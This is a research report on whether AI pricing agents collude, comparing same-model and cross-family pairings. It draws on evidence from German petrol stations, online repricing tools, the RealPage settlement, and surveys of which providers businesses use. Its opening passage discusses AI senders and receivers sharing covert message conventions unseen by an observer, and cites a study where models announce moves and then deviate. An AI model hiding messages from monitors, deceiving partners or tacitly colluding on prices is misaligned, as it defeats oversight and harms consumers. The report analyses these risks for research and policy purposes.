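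The partner matters because, as Motwani and colleagues explain, sender and receiver must attach the same hidden meaning to a message. They must either already share a convention or work one out by similar reasoning. Two copies have the same training and tend to make the same choices, so if they succeed, they may have started with the same convention. Their success is therefore weak evidence that either could agree on one with a stranger. The hints used by Hu and colleagues' Hanabi players had the same problem.

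### Comparing same-family and cross-family receivers

A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the receiver while keeping the sender, task and observer fixed. If success depends on shared training, it should drop when the receiver comes from another model family, but most of it should remain if the sender can establish a convention with unfamiliar models.

A drop could also mean that the new receiver is a weaker model. Testing both models in both roles deals with this. In the following invented example, each cell is the share of messages that the receiver understands:

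| | Model A receives | Model B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model A sends | 80% | 40% |
| Model B sends | 30% | 60% |

Write $S_{AB}$ for the success rate when A sends and B receives. The advantage of belonging to the same family is

$$\frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2} - \frac{S_{AB}+S_{BA}}{2}$$

or 70% − 35% = 35 percentage points. Each model sends once and receives once in both halves of the formula, so general differences in skill cancel out if they simply add up. Comparing only A's two results would give 40 points, because B is also a slightly worse receiver.

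If a receiver that guessed would be right 10% of the time, the cross-family average of 35% is 25 points above chance. Some of that gap could reflect an ability to agree with unfamiliar models, but some could come from the overlap in training between providers that Cao and Hu describe.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison for covert messages. Agrawal and colleagues' mixed auction is not a substitute, because its sellers messaged each other in ordinary English, which both models already understood.

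Even public messages can mean different things to different models. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six repeated games, both in groups of copies of one model and in mixed groups. Each agent made a private plan, announced a move publicly and then chose its actual move. In the mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not. The games were not markets, but sellers with the same mismatch could explicitly agree on a price floor and still undercut it in the next round.

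## Evidence from real markets on which pairings occur

Experiments that pair copies of the same model describe ordinary markets only if competitors usually run the same software. In field studies, researchers can often tell that a seller uses pricing software, and sometimes how fast it reacts, but rarely which software it is.

### German petrol stations

The closest evidence to a field test of pairings comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

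No public record shows which stations adopted algorithmic pricing, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. A working paper of the same title, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), describes the method. The researchers looked at 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 for abrupt changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other.

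This test identifies 3,323 stations as adopters. More than half of them adopted in the spring or summer of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available. The shifts were moderate. At stations where the number of price changes jumped, it rose from about six a day to nine, and at stations where response times changed sharply, they fell from 64 minutes to 54. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the published version uses four habits and classes about 20% of stations as adopters.

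Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices often subsidise new technology, and their decisions are unlikely to depend on conditions at a single station.

The 2021 estimates for postcodes with exactly two stations were:

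| Stations that adopted | Number of markets by the end of 2018 | Change in margin, cents per litre (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 780 | Baseline margin of 8.4 |
| One | 390 | −0.8 (−2.4 to 0.8) |
| Both | About 100 | +3.2 (0.8 to 5.6) |

The increase of 3.2 cents is 38% of the baseline margin. The figure was 28% in Assad's 2020 draft, and Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for the published version. The interval in the table runs from about 10% to 66%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

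Other results point towards tacit collusion. After both stations adopted pricing algorithms, each became 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Most of the increase in margins came at least a year after both had adopted. Assad and colleagues compare this delay with the long training periods of Q-learning agents. The resemblance is loose. At nine price changes a day, a station makes only about 3,300 a year, while the agents in Calvano and colleagues' study needed at least 400,000 rounds.

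None of this shows that the two stations used the same software. The researchers compared markets where both stations had pricing software of any kind with markets where one or neither did. Two programs could learn to match price cuts quickly whether they were copies of one program or came from different suppliers. The researchers also could not find out any supplier's market share. They cite a trade magazine that described the product of a Danish company, a2i, as available in Germany from 2017, but the company told them it had never been active there. Their results held when they looked only at neighbouring stations of different brands, but two brands can buy from the same supplier.

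In the petrol study, the markets where margins did not rise paired a station that had adopted an algorithm with one that had not, so they provide little evidence about how two different algorithms would behave together. Keppo and colleagues read too much into the study when they cite it as a sign that coordination may require similar algorithms.

### Online sellers with unequal software

Online retailing offers clearer evidence that different kinds of sellers compete with each other. Brown and MacKay collected more than three million hourly price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some did so more often than others. The faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that took rivals' prices into account. A simulation in which all sellers use the same algorithm and set prices simultaneously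 would misdescribe this market in both respects.

In theory, a difference in how quickly sellers change their prices can raise prices even without collusion. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect among petrol stations and found no significant change in a station's margin after only its rival adopted a pricing algorithm. This may be because the difference in speed was small, since stations already changed their prices several times a day before adopting.

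Prices on online marketplaces can fall at first when a seller adopts a repricing tool, which adjusts the seller's price automatically. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, sellers that started using these tools cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by 10%. The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage competitors to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11%.

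If both effects occurred in one market, the price would end up roughly where it began. But they come from different events, and the resulting price cycles were rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Competitors followed the increase, which is important for the choice of partner because a resetting strategy needs a rival that reacts to prices. That rival may be a different program or a person who wants to stay just below the cheapest competitor.

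### What job advertisements reveal

Most evidence from the wider economy is about how many firms have adopted AI pricing. The Kansas City Fed notes that firms do not publicly report this, so *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counted US job advertisements that mentioned pricing and required AI skills. These jobs' share of all pricing jobs grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, but peaked at only 1.5%, in 2021. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to advertise them.

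These figures measure hiring, which can differ from use. A small firm that subscribes to a finished product may never advertise for a specialist, while Deloitte, the consultancy that placed the most advertisements, may have wanted some of these employees for clients' projects. The data therefore cannot show whether two competitors built their own systems or bought the same one.

Firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, but this is weak evidence of collusion. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. The monopolist has no rivals whose software could affect its prices.

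### When competitors share a supplier

In US rental housing, competing landlords are known to have used the same supplier, RealPage, which sells software that helps landlords set rents. The US government and several states sued the company. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on nonpublic, competitively sensitive information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices.

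The government filed a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The judgment covers only RealPage, and WSOC-TV reported that the wider case remained active. The government had also sued six large landlords. The court approved a settlement with one of them, Greystar, in March, and had entered a final judgment for another, LivCor, by the start of July. Because of the settlements, the court did not have to decide whether the software had actually raised rents.

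A common supplier can pool rivals' private data, which two copies of a model cannot do. Suppose one landlord keeps its advertised rent the same but quietly gives new tenants a month free. If each landlord runs its own copy of a language model, the rival's copy receives only the advertised rent, so it cannot respond to the discount. A supplier that receives both landlords' leases can account for the discount when it recommends a rent to the rival.

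Pooled data could make secret price cuts much less attractive, because a rival that notices a cut can respond to it. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiment with unequal data supports the theory behind the RealPage case. The experiment supports the general point that information matters, but its better-informed seller saw only the rival's past prices, not the rival's private records.

Under the settlement, competing landlords can still use the same RealPage program, but it can no longer use one landlord's confidential data to set another's rent. Their markets should therefore become more like the same-model experiments, although the ban on training with confidential data appears to exempt data from older leases.

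Amazon sellers who use the same repricing tool may already be in this position. An opinion article in The Sling finds no obvious sharing of sensitive data among these tools, although their makers advertise that the tools avoid price wars. Shared software has also affected prices in online advertising. Assad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that advertisers bid through the same intermediary and paid less because of this, at the expense of the platform selling the ad space.

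### Language models that already set prices

Few companies have said publicly that they use language models to help set prices. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic as users of generative AI pricing tools, along with Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Keppo and colleagues add that Delta uses such a tool for only some domestic fares. They also mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop. In January 2026 they judged these uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

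None of these examples shows which models two competitors use. The Xianyu example suggests one way same-model markets could arise, since a marketplace can offer one tool to thousands of competing sellers. Delta's competitors could use anything from an older revenue-management program to the same product as Delta. Lee expects real markets to be mixed because vendors of pricing tools build on different language models, but offers no data on this. Competitors with different pricing products could also share a model if their vendors build on the same one.

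### How often two sellers would share a provider

General figures on business use of language models give a rough idea of how often competitors would share a provider by chance, but they vary widely. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The executives expected its share to be 53% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. AIgazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* reports that Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, put Anthropic first in 2025 with 40%. Each firm has invested in the company that its survey puts first.

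*State of LLMs September 2025* (Langfuse, 2025) uses records from more than 20,000 organisations that monitor their AI applications with Langfuse's software. The last two columns of the table apply the sum-of-shares formula for a chance match, extended to four sellers. This calculation assumes that sellers choose independently and in proportion to these shares.

| Source | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Two sellers share a provider | Four sellers all share one |
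|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Executives' forecast for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| Menlo Ventures | Spending in 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 28% | 3% |
| Langfuse | Recorded use, September 2025 | 55% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 9% |

The surveys differ on which company leads, but they imply similar chances that competing sellers use the same provider. Both sellers would share a provider in about a third of two-seller markets, and all four would share one in fewer than a tenth of four-seller markets. On these figures, same-provider pairs would be common, but markets like Lee's, where every seller used Claude, would be unusual.

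Two companies are less likely to share a model than a provider, since each provider sells several models and Langfuse alone tracked 59. Companies also often use more than one provider. In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. A company might write software with one provider's model and set prices with the other's.

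These shares cover business use in general, and pricing could be more concentrated. If most hotels in a city bought the same pricing product, almost every hotel would face a rival with the same model, even if the wider market were evenly divided. A single company's agents can all be copies of one model, so same-model tests are appropriate there.

No public dataset matches the language model that sets one seller's prices with the model that sets its rival's. Legal advice may help keep this information private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that tells clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret the disclosure as a way to collude.

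Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. Researchers could combine the census with the German price data to test whether margins rose more where both stations had the same supplier. The estimate might still be imprecise, because both stations had adopted pricing software in only about 100 of the two-station markets by the end of 2018, and the test would split those markets into ones with a shared supplier and ones with different suppliers.
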